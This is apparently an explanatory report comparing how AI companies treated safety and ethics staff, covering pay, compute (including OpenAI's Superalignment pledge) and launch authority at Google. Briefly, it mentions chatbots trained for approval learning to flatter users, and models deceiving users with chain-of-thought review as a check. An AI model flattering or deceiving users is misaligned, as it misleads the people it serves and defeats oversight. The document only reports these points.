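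Occupation made a much bigger difference to pay than field did. In Anthropic's 2026 job advertisements, the midpoint of the pay range was $425,000 for an alignment researcher and $265,000 for the chemical weapons policy manager. Both are safety jobs, yet the researcher's midpoint was 60% higher.

The mix of jobs alone could make safety staff look favoured. For example, at the 2026 midpoints, a safety team of eight researchers and two policy managers would average $393,000 (8 × $425,000 plus 2 × $265,000, divided by 10). An ethics team of three researchers and seven policy managers would average about $329,000 (3 × $425,000 plus 7 × $287,500, divided by 10). Safety staff would earn about 20% more on average, even though researchers earn the same on both teams and policy managers earn more on the ethics team. These job mixes are invented, but they fit the general impression that ethics teams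 employ more policy specialists.

The gap can still do harm. If a company decides that safety problems need researchers and ethics problems need policy managers, it is also deciding which group will be better paid. Equal pay for equal jobs would leave such a gap in place, so closing it would require changing whom the company hires.

### Shares and bonuses

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer shares on top of the advertised salary, and OpenAI also pays some employees performance bonuses. Neither company's advertisements give the value of the shares, and the shares could easily be worth more than any difference in the table.

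Suppose two researchers each earn a salary of $425,000 and are each given $400,000 in shares on joining, spread over four years. If the company's share price quadruples between the first researcher's arrival and the second's, the first grant is then worth $1.6 million. The first researcher now receives $825,000 a year in salary and shares, 57% more than the second's $525,000, only because the company hired the first researcher earlier.

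Pay in shares favours whichever group a company hired first, and anyone it offered more. It also gives the company leverage over employees. OpenAI's exit agreements, for example, put departing employees' shares at risk. Two people doing the same job can also start at opposite ends of a salary range, which at Anthropic in 2026 could mean a difference of $150,000. Similar job advertisements are good evidence that a company set similar pay scales, but what people actually received could still have differed widely.

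### Unpaid work and promotion

Some early ethics staff may not have been paid for the work at all. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, and found that 11 were volunteering for responsible AI work outside their official jobs. The other 15 had official roles. More than half of the 26 worked on their projects alone.

The researchers found many of their interviewees through other interviewees, so 11 in 26 is not an estimate for the whole industry. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. But they show how this kind of work can hold back a career.

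The main problem was that companies had no good way to measure ethics work. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and the rate at which customers left. An engineer who raises sign-ups by 2% can cite that figure in a performance review, but a colleague who persuades the team to drop a biased feature can't count the complaints this prevented, and may have delayed a launch. Most interviewees said they lacked measures that captured the effect of their work, and some said that performance reviews ignored it. Companies also tended to reward complicated technical solutions, so someone who found a simple fix or interviewed users was at a disadvantage.

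Some volunteers risked their own promotion by investigating possible bias in models that were close to release. In several cases, the company set up a full-time team only after seeing their results. The company paid nothing for its first evidence of a problem, and the volunteers still had to explain to their managers what they had been doing.

Safety staff could have the same difficulty, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen can't be measured either. But many are researchers, who can point to papers and experiments when they seek promotion. One of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said people working on problems in actual products sometimes couldn't publish because the data was private. Safety staff might therefore be promoted faster, but there seem to be no data on promotion rates to test this. Rakova and colleagues also left out people in purely research jobs, who would have been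 the closest match to safety researchers.

### Staffing, budgets and burnout

More recent research shows that ethics work has become a more regular job, though usually an understaffed one. The widest survey is Deng and colleagues' August 2026 review, which covers peer-reviewed studies up to August 2025. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. Two of them took notes on each paper, and the whole group helped sort the findings into themes.

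Of the 161 studies in the review, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so the review mostly reports what practitioners said about their own working conditions. More than 120 papers mention the low priority of responsible AI. This shows that the complaint is common but not how serious the shortage is, since people in most jobs would like more staff and money. All nine researchers had written papers that qualified for the review, so they were partly summarising their own work. Because five of them work at Microsoft, the bleak findings are a little more credible than the favourable ones.

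Many of the studies described responsible AI teams as badly understaffed, but they almost always compared them with product teams rather than safety teams. The ethics teams were especially short of designers, policy specialists and people who work with users, and the people in those jobs often had little job security. Companies tended to assign engineers and data scientists to building models first. Even managers who did responsible AI work themselves often gave new posts to product development.

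Ethics staff were often short of money and time because they had to work within budgets and deadlines set by the teams whose products they were checking. Some said they could test for bias only superficially, although they knew how to do a deeper analysis. Leaders often resisted when the work would cost money or delay a release, and ethics staff seldom had the authority to insist.

Many people responded by taking on tasks well beyond their formal roles. The studies often cite this as a cause of burnout, which gave some of them a reason to leave. In several studies, practitioners said that other colleagues had avoided the work from the start because different work came with more resources. That could perpetuate the shortage, since a team that can't attract good engineers will have fewer results to show when it asks for more money.

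Deng and colleagues found some improvement. Studies from 2024 and 2025 describe more jobs devoted to responsible AI, although product development still had far more staff. Some companies had also made good model documentation a performance target, which gives employees something to show at their reviews. The target may also encourage them to concentrate on paperwork, and practitioners in several studies already feared that their work was turning into box-ticking.

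## Who got computing power and research money?

The best-documented shortage of compute at these companies affected a safety group, OpenAI's Superalignment team. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far for research on controlling AI smarter than people. By most accounts, the team never got close to that amount before OpenAI disbanded it ten months later. Ethics staff often lacked money and time, but much of their research depends more on finding people to study than on compute.

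### How OpenAI divides its compute

AI companies ration compute because almost every team could use more than it gets. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders give each team a compute budget and reassess it every quarter. A team that needs more before the next reset can request "flex" compute, which is extra time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Senior executives grant or refuse the request. The system seems to have changed little since. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, describes researchers applying to top executives for computing "credits", as they do at other large technology companies.

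Suppose a team has 500 GPUs for a 13-week quarter, and in week three it thinks of an experiment that needs 2,000 GPUs for two weeks. With only its own GPUs, the team would have to stop all other work for eight weeks to run it (2,000 × 2 ÷ 500). If executives refuse to provide more, the team can run a smaller experiment or wait for the next quarter. Refusals probably do the most damage to new lines of research, because teams can't include those ideas in their budget requests before they have them.

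Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, described the competition for GPUs at OpenAI in an email to colleagues on 19 November 2023. The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *Why Sam Altman was fired* reproduces it in full. Scott wrote that OpenAI had given staff and GPUs to ChatGPT and its other products because they were succeeding, and that researchers blamed those products for their wait for GPUs. He thought the researchers failed to see that OpenAI would have had far fewer GPUs without the products. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing capacity, so Scott was not a neutral observer. The researchers he meant were training new models, which suggests that even the people building OpenAI's next generation of AI felt short of compute.

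### The Superalignment team's shortage

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) named Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, as leaders of the new team. They hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then using vast amounts of compute to run it at scale. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) noted that most of the existing alignment team joined them. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% of compute was "not a small amount".

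Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never provided it. The team received far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, but others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

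OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, so readers can't judge how close they were to the decisions. Leike made much the same complaint under his own name after resigning in May 2024, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever had left days earlier. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs.

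Five of the sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to fire him but said he regretted it after the staff rebelled. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, although he did not formally leave the company until the following May. The sources said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to get it more compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

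Both accounts could be true, since a team can start with too little and then get even less. If the shortage began in November, it would look like a result of Sutskever's fall. If it began earlier, then even a co-founder with a board seat couldn't get what the company had publicly promised. Scott's email gives some support to the earlier date. He wrote that Altman had already promoted Jakub Pachocki, who used to work for Sutskever, to lead the main research on new models, so Sutskever's influence may have been declining before he voted against Altman.

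In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Older chips do less work per hour, so the team's share of processing power may have been lower still. Tech Brew gives no source for the figure. The investigation drew partly on private notes by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, but the figure must have come from somewhere else because he left OpenAI well before the Superalignment team existed. The figure fits what Kahn's sources told him, but it is less certain than the finding that the team received much less than 20%.

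Executives also refused requests from staff who did not work on safety. The Financial Times interviewed ten current and former OpenAI employees for a 2026 report. People close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models were often denied resources or got too little to test their ideas. The teams making image and video models felt neglected. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning, asked for more compute and staff for a different line of research, and leaders refused. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still accounted for most of OpenAI's compute.

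These refusals came roughly two years after OpenAI turned down the Superalignment team, but they still make it less likely that executives were simply hostile to safety. A company under pressure to improve ChatGPT would have had reason to refuse all of these teams. The Superalignment team's case differed mainly because OpenAI had publicly made that team a promise.

### What did the 20% mean?

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate this, and offered three possible readings. To compare them, suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year.

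| Reading | Units each year | Total over four years | Units due after ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 80 | About 17 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 20 | About 4 |
| 1% to 2% for three years, then the rest | 1 to 2, then 14 to 17 | 20 | About 1 to 2 |

Over the whole period, the most generous reading gives the team four times as much compute as the others. The readings differ even more at ten months, when OpenAI closed the team. If the New Yorker's figure refers to the same 100 units, the team had received about one or two units by then. That is less than half of what 5% a year would have provided and about a tenth of what 20% a year would have provided. But that amount would have been on schedule if OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year.

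Delivering the compute late would have made some sense, because the plan called for huge amounts only after the team had built its automated researcher. A new team of about 25 people could hardly have used a fifth of OpenAI's compute straight away. But executives refused compute for experiments the team wanted to run. OpenAI then closed the team in the first year, long before any large delivery in the fourth. Its leaders may not have broken the literal promise, but they left the team unable to plan around it.

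OpenAI had promised the compute for aligning superintelligent AI, not for the Superalignment team alone. It called that team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute. Compute that other teams spent on the same problem would therefore count toward the promise, but compute for reducing bias or disinformation would not, because OpenAI described that work in the same announcement as separate and already under way.

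When Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said they would put more emphasis on testing the models the company was developing. That July, five US senators sent Altman a letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), asking whether OpenAI still planned to honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing power it was actually devoting to safety research. OpenAI said it would keep its promise, NDTV reported. On 1 August, Altman wrote that at least a fifth of OpenAI's computing power would go to "safety efforts across the entire company".

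Altman presented this as a restatement of the original pledge, but his version was broader. "Safety efforts" could include work on current models, and perhaps even an ethics worker's tests for bias. He also left out the words "secured to date", so readers could think the 20% also applied to computing power OpenAI acquired later.

### How a fixed amount shrinks as a share

Leaving out those three words could make a large difference, because OpenAI's compute was growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company reported using about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. The following table shows a hypothetical company that sets aside 20 of its 100 units of compute for safety and never adds to them, while its total triples every year.

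| Years since the promise | Total compute | Set aside for safety | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 20 | 0.2% |

OpenAI's processing power grew even faster than its electricity use, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, at the end of 2023 and about 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 total is 20,600 chips, or only 1.2% of the 2025 total. A fifth of the 2025 total is about 349,000, so the narrow and broad versions of the promise differed about 17-fold by the end of that year. The real gap was probably wider, because OpenAI made the original pledge five months before the 2023 estimate, when it presumably had fewer chips.

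OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run its products for users. It used the other half for research and training, which compete more directly with safety research for chips, and 20,600 chips would have been about 2.4% of that half.

A shrinking share of compute need not hurt a team that experiments on small models, as long as it has as many chips as before. It matters more for teams that study the newest models, which usually take more compute to run and retrain. More chips may not be enough, though. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment still needs ways to turn additional compute into models that are more honest, follow intentions better and are easier to monitor. If so, a company could give safety staff a large share of its compute and see little improvement until they find methods that benefit from it.

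Outside estimates don't help much in finding the actual share for safety. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, separates compute for research and development from other compute but has no category for safety. Chen's claim about long-term research at OpenAI doesn't establish the share either, since such research could include building more capable models.

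Any published figure would also need a definition of safety work. A company that trains its current model to refuse requests for help with weapons could count the computing time as safety work or as ordinary product development. The same problem makes Anthropic's safety headcount hard to compare with Google DeepMind's. The four years covered by OpenAI's promise end in July 2027. The company could show whether it kept the promise by publishing how much compute it delivered each year, which teams used it, and the total from which it calculated the 20%.

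### What ethics research needs instead

Suppose an ethics researcher wants to know whether a new chatbot makes lonely people emotionally dependent on it. She may need several hundred participants for several weeks and a psychologist to help choose the measures. She would also want records of real users' behavior, and access to the chatbot early enough for her results to change it. She needs some compute to run the chatbot, but a large GPU budget would not get her the rest. Product managers may control the user records and the release date, and Deng and colleagues found that product teams often set the budget too.

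The best recent evidence on these needs is *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents rated how much various barriers had affected their research with human participants, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, lack of participants 1.8 and lack of collaborators 1.7. Technical researchers did not differ significantly from social scientists or governance researchers on any of the resource barriers, so studying people seems to be slow and expensive for safety staff too.

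One interviewee had to abandon a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, after losing a major grant. Another said a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Both figures are individual estimates from people who worked in universities, where computational experiments are often small. At an AI company, the computational work could easily cost more than the human study. A safety team that used 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, would use $1.44 million of compute. That is nearly five times the cost of the neuroscience study, so a company that can afford the safety experiment can also afford the human study.

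Research with people also faces obstacles that money doesn't remove. One researcher had to recruit several times because scammers kept posing as qualified participants, and three who worked on health found it hard to reach medical specialists or patients. Another said fieldwork could take ten times as long for a smaller study. The only interviewee from industry said companies update some models too often to test each version on people. Interviewees also said companies and non-profits lacked the formal ethics review that universities use to approve research on people.

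About 71% of the survey respondents were academics, so the study is better evidence of what this research requires than of what Google or Meta gave its staff. Company researchers may even have an advantage, because their employers hold data on how huge numbers of people use AI, but ethics staff benefit only if the company lets them use it.

The closest example at OpenAI is Andrea Vallone, who led its research on how models should behave. Two people familiar with her departure told the Financial Times that the company had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The newspaper listed her among those who left over OpenAI's shift of resources towards the chatbot, but it did not report that anyone had refused her compute, data or staff. Her task may instead have been impossible because protecting those users could mean making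 the product less appealing to them.

Outside funding may have favoured safety more clearly. Bo and colleagues argue that past grant programmes mainly supported technical safety research, citing OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. At a conference meant to bring the two fields together, one governance researcher felt that "the safety groups have money and presence". This evidence is thin and concerns the wider field rather than staff at the same company, but it suggests that an ethics researcher whose employer refused to pay for a human study could not count on outside funding.

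## Who could reach decision-makers and stop a launch?

The public record is fullest for Google. Its executives could stop a launch, but no public evidence shows that safety or ethics staff could do so against the executives' wishes. Both groups sometimes got to present their views to leaders. They differed more in how close they worked to the people building the models, though this difference did not strictly follow the split between safety and ethics. In August 2026 Google apparently left its alignment researchers in the laboratory that builds its Gemini models, but decided to move a team that included weapons-risk testers into the division that handles lobbying.

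Leaders' attention, knowledge of what the company is building and the authority to stop it do not always go together. A team that can block any chatbot release will seldom do so if it first sees each chatbot two days before launch. Another team may test the same chatbot for months and brief the chief executive on its faults, but be unable to stop its release.

### RESIN and its 500 reviews

Google's Responsible Innovation team, RESIN, was the closest thing the company had to an internal inspector. According to *Google restructures its principal AI ethics group*, the team had about 30 people and checked more than 500 projects against the company's AI principles in 2023, including Bard, Google's rival to ChatGPT. If one person handled each review, every member did about one every three weeks. RESIN evidently knew about a lot of what Google was building, but it can't have examined every project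 in depth.

The number of reviews is weak evidence of RESIN's authority. To judge its authority, we would need to know how many projects it stopped, delayed or changed, but Google doesn't seem to have published those figures. Even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret. Product teams that expect a strict review will fix problems or drop doubtful ideas beforehand, so a powerful reviewer may rarely have to refuse anything.

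Jen Gennai, who founded and led RESIN, left suddenly around January 2024. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* reports that Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left the same month, and that Google moved 90% of the staff to Trust and Safety and kept 10% in RESIN. In a team of 30, about 27 people would have moved and three stayed. Three people could not have done 500 reviews a year, so most of the reviewing must have moved with the staff or stopped.

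Most RESIN members changed teams but stayed within Google's global affairs division. RESIN already belonged to the compliance office, which was part of that division, and so was Trust and Safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. The more serious loss for them was probably Gennai, along with a team that existed only to review projects against the principles. Trust and Safety also had to deal with many other kinds of abuse.

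Google's principles also changed. The 2018 version listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. Turner, the DeepMind researcher who resigned in 2026, says that the principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018 and that the company removed both prohibitions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, has since described the test as whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

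This change probably weakened Google's reviewers, whichever division they worked in. A reviewer can enforce a ban on weapons by pointing to it. If the rule is to weigh benefits against harms, the reviewer has to win an argument about the size of each, often against senior people who want the project to go ahead. An advantage of the new rule is that it can allow harmless or useful projects that a fixed ban would block because nobody foresaw them.

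Reviews could still matter after the change. In February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. According to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026), company records indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Google cited a lack of resources. The review may not have caused the withdrawal, but Google had submitted its proposal only a few weeks earlier, and it would be odd to discover a lack of resources so soon. Outsiders don't know which team did the review or who made the final decision. The case also concerned a contract bid, so we can't tell from it whether the same reviewers could have held back a new version of Gemini.

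### Closer to the models, then further away

When Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind in April 2024, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that he wanted the teams "closer to where the models are built and scaled". In the same note, which Google published, he said the company was standardising the requirements for launching AI features. His reasoning for the move was sound, because a researcher who works alongside the developers can hear about a planned feature early and test a rough version while it is still easy to change, whereas someone in another division may see only the finished model, after a launch date has been set.

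Pichai ended the note by telling staff that Google was a business and not a place "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". He did not single out ethics staff, but some of their subjects, such as surveillance and military uses of AI, are hard to discuss without politics.

Two years later, Google was about to move a team in the opposite direction, transferring its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. This is according to Blueprint for Free Speech's account of an August 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Some members feared for the independence of their research. They also expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which could leave them unable to ask the right research questions. DIGITIMES adds that staff worried about missing cybersecurity threats in new models.

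A team with its full staff and budget could still miss an important research question if it doesn't know what developers have changed in a model. For example, a tester who doesn't know that a model now has long-term memory won't think to study whether users become more attached to a chatbot that remembers them.

Some members asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, and Google refused. Their requests are better evidence than general complaints, because these people knew the laboratory and were willing to change jobs to remain there. They may have had other motives, such as hoping for better career prospects in research than in a policy division. The reports don't include the number of people who asked.

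Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. It said that many teams worked on safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products". That is plausible, because most of RESIN's former staff had gone to Trust and Safety, and if that department was still part of global affairs, the move would put two groups of specialists in the same division. But Pichai's argument in 2024 had been about distance from the model builders, and Google did not explain in its reply why that no longer mattered. Google also described the teams' role as informing safety, which means they have a right to give advice.

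Before the move, at least some safety staff at DeepMind already shared a boss with policy staff. Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, a profile of a DeepMind vice president, describes Lue as overseeing the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. If the 90 people were among those safety staff, their senior manager's priorities may not have changed much, and the main loss would be their place in DeepMind.

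DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team does not appear to have been part of the transfer. By July 2026 its researchers were working directly with Gemini's developers on the behaviour of current models. In August Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory from Hassabis. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Kavukcuoglu would report to Pichai and oversee both Gemini and frontier research. They did not mention the alignment team, but it was a research team in DeepMind, so it most likely had the same boss as the model builders. If so, an alignment researcher who disagreed with a Gemini developer could go to one executive responsible for both, while the responsibility team would have to take the same disagreement to another division.

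On this evidence, Google treated alignment researchers better than ethics staff. But the responsibility team did both safety and ethics work, and its weapons-risk testers were due to move along with its ethics staff. Google seems to have separated people who research how to build safer models from people who assess the models that others build. Ethics staff were more exposed to the change because more of them assess models.

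Even the alignment researchers may have lost some access to leaders. According to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers described power shifting from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. They said the laboratory was losing some of its independence because Hassabis would no longer be chief executive and no one would replace him. One of them called it a "small step" in a longer trend. A Google spokesperson said Hassabis was moving to an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. The engineers were not speaking about safety in particular, and the change might make the boss easier to reach for a safety researcher in California.

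### What ethics staff could change without authority

Ethics staff at other companies also had more success in setting up checks than in changing products. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Jonathan Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight technology companies in the United States between February and July 2023. They chose people whose work was meant to affect products, such as engineers and product managers, and left out pure researchers, lawyers and policy staff. Twenty-one of the interviewees were full-time employees, and five were contractors or volunteers. Five of the companies mainly served businesses, and three were social media firms.

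The researchers asked separately whether ethics staff could make their practices routine at the company and whether those practices changed any products. Staff had often made their practices routine by building reusable tools for measuring harm, getting companies to require documentation of their models, and adding steps to the release process. But the researchers found a large gap between these practices and the direction a product took. Ethics staff had no authority over the product and needed support from leaders. They also struggled to make a case about harms that had not happened yet, and their work conflicted with product teams' deadlines and plans for new features.

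One interviewee described a team that had its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its members had to "go out and find the products to work with." Nobody had to tell such teams what was coming, so they relied heavily on personal relationships. Some ran workshops on fairness or on famous technology scandals, partly so that colleagues would know they existed. These efforts led to useful collaborations but took time away from measuring and reducing harm.

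Access also varied between projects. An applied scientist at a company with relatively established responsible AI practices said product teams had brought the scientist's team in at different stages of development and let it see different amounts of their work. The people who agreed to cooperate often had a personal interest in ethics or fairness. Ethics staff therefore probably had the least access to the teams that thought least about these subjects, where a review might have found the most problems.

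Ethics staff did persuade product teams with two arguments, that a change would help the company comply with regulation or that it would make the product better. A speech-recognition tool that misunderstands people with certain accents is a worse product, so its manager has a reason to fix it. But neither argument gives a manager a reason to change a legal tool that works perfectly and helps employers watch their staff. The researchers call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the business term for the simplest version of a product that a company can release. It covers legal compliance and quality but leaves little room for asking whether the company should build something at all.

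Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher who joined DeepMind in 2017, is an example of an ethicist whose advice the company used. Gabriel argued that a chatbot trained to win users' approval would learn that flattery is the most efficient way to get it. According to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), this research influenced how Google trains Gemini. DeepMind staff also use a framework from Gabriel's team to consider how a model's behaviour serves the AI system, its user, its developer and society. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, gives no details of what Google changed, so we can't judge how large the influence was. But the example fits the pattern in the interviews, because Google had a commercial reason to listen, since people can't rely on an assistant that always agrees with them.

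The interviews are limited evidence of unequal status. They took place within months of the layoffs at Twitter and Microsoft, which may have made people more pessimistic about their influence. The study does not name the companies, and it did not compare ethics staff with safety staff. Safety researchers might have had as much trouble persuading the same product managers, or more, since the harms in safety work are even more speculative.

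### Who approves a new model?

Safety staff have one advantage in that argument, because companies that build frontier models have published frameworks describing which dangerous capabilities call for extra protection. A safety researcher can cite a threshold the company set for itself. Most of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed instead had to tailor their arguments to each product team.

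Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without added safeguards. Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) explains how the company uses these levels when releasing a model. Staff test the model for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and compare the results with the levels. The company decides whether the model needs more safeguards, and DeepMind's Launch Review forum then approves the release. Applications that use the model, such as a new feature in Google's browser, go through separate reviews.

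The forum "approves model releases", which gives it formal power to stop a launch, but the report doesn't specify who sits on the forum, whether any safety staff have a vote, or whether an executive can overrule it. Who can actually stop a launch depends on those details. For example, if two of the forum's seven members came from safety teams, they would need at least two allies to stop a launch under majority voting, but either could stop it alone if approval had to be unanimous.

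Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, its parent company. The council discusses long-term risks, including technical safety, and makes recommendations to management and the board. This brings safety to the attention of the company's most senior people, but the council's role is advisory, and a subject can reach the board without the researchers who study it being present. At a lower level, the advertisement for Google DeepMind's *Emerging Impacts Manager* describes staff who assess the effects of the laboratory's research and advise others, including a responsibility and safety council. The job covers both ethics and safety and is also advisory.

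When Google released Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against its thresholds and why it considered the model safe to deploy. It also gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside evaluators such as Apollo Research. These practices probably strengthen the position of Google's safety staff. A manager will find it harder to ignore a bad test result if the company has to explain its reasoning in public and outsiders may have found the same problem.

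Google also added a topic that interests ethics staff, harmful manipulation, to the version of its framework used for Gemini 3. The new threshold covers a model's ability to systematically and substantially change what people believe or do in ways that could cause severe harm. Someone who studies how chatbots influence their users can now connect that research to a release decision. But a chatbot that makes some lonely users a little more dependent on it would probably fall well below the threshold, and the researcher would still have to persuade a product team.

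The *Progress Report* does not state how many releases Google delayed or cancelled for safety reasons. It does say that one group of testers, the Content Adversarial Red Team, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Like RESIN's 500 reviews, this figure measures how much work the team did. Google could show how much authority its reviewers have by publishing the number of launches they held up, even without naming the products.

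A framework also needs people to apply it, and outsiders can't always tell who they are. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed about whether the company's Preparedness team still existed in August 2026. We therefore know more about the thresholds companies have set than about what happens when a safety researcher believes a model has crossed one and a senior executive disagrees.

### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

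Turner, a safety researcher at Google, describes trying to influence a decision about a contract in the months before he resigned. The contract was not part of his job, so his account is only indirect evidence of his team's role in a launch. But he tried nearly every route to Google's leaders open to an employee, and recorded the result of each.

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner feared that Google would accept the Pentagon's terms, and posted a message in an internal DeepMind channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic. More than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He then organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and gathered about 250 signatures within a day or two. Dean publicly signed a legal brief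 supporting Anthropic, which was unusual for an executive of a competing company.

Senior managers told Turner throughout March that Google's leaders cared about the same issues he did and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. He didn't believe them and wrote a memo explaining why, but as far as he could tell, it changed few minds. He also used holiday time to write a 25-page proposal for what Google could offer instead, with feedback from experts in military and surveillance law.

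The proposal had two main restrictions. Google's AI could not be part of a system that selected and attacked targets without appropriate human control over each attack, and no one could use it to sift bulk data and build profiles of people who were not already under investigation. A seven-person body of senior staff, appointed by the chief scientist, would review defence contracts. Google Cloud, the division that sells AI to governments, would have two of the seats. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days.

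Turner's proposed review body would have advised the chief scientist and Pichai, but it would not have had a veto. If they ignored its advice, a yearly report to all of Google's AI employees would have disclosed it. The proposal would have given a group of staff the right to know about contracts and to be heard on them, and made it embarrassing for leaders to overrule the group in secret.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent a direct message to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner sent it to them and got no answer. After he reminded them, one referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him he would not hear back for months. He then asked the senior pair to decide only whether Hassabis should look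 at the proposal again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but they did not reply.

News of Google's deal with the Pentagon came out on 27 April, less than four weeks after Turner wrote to Hassabis. Turner learned of it at 11.45 at night from a group chat on Signal. He writes that Google never announced the deal internally. More than 600 employees, including Turner, had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work.

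The head of the laboratory answered Turner's proposal and asked for an evaluation, which is more attention than most employees could expect for an unsolicited plan. But the evaluation never happened. Although Turner could reach the head of the laboratory, he had no influence over the staff who handled the matter and no way of knowing how close Google was to signing.

The contract allowed the Pentagon to use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. It included a statement that the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Google also had to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. This could limit the authority of safety staff, because the company may help a customer loosen a filter that they insisted on before a model's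 release.

Turner also thinks that the deal undermines alignment work. One way to catch a model deceiving its users is to have trained people read its chain of thought, the notes in which it reasons about a task. Google's staff could not do this on a classified military system, and Turner doubts that the military would have people trained to do it, though he acknowledges that it could develop the expertise. If it doesn't, no trained person would be checking the model's reasoning in a setting where a failure could be especially dangerous.

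Other sources support parts of Turner's account. Fortune (2026) reported the backlash in May and quoted his public post that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) notes that multiple employees had said publicly that they resigned over the deal. But the only source for Turner's exchanges with Hassabis and the policy staff is Turner himself. He describes private conversations only briefly, tells readers that they can't verify his descriptions, and allows that the policy staff may have had a legitimate reason for not responding, such as being forbidden to discuss the negotiations.

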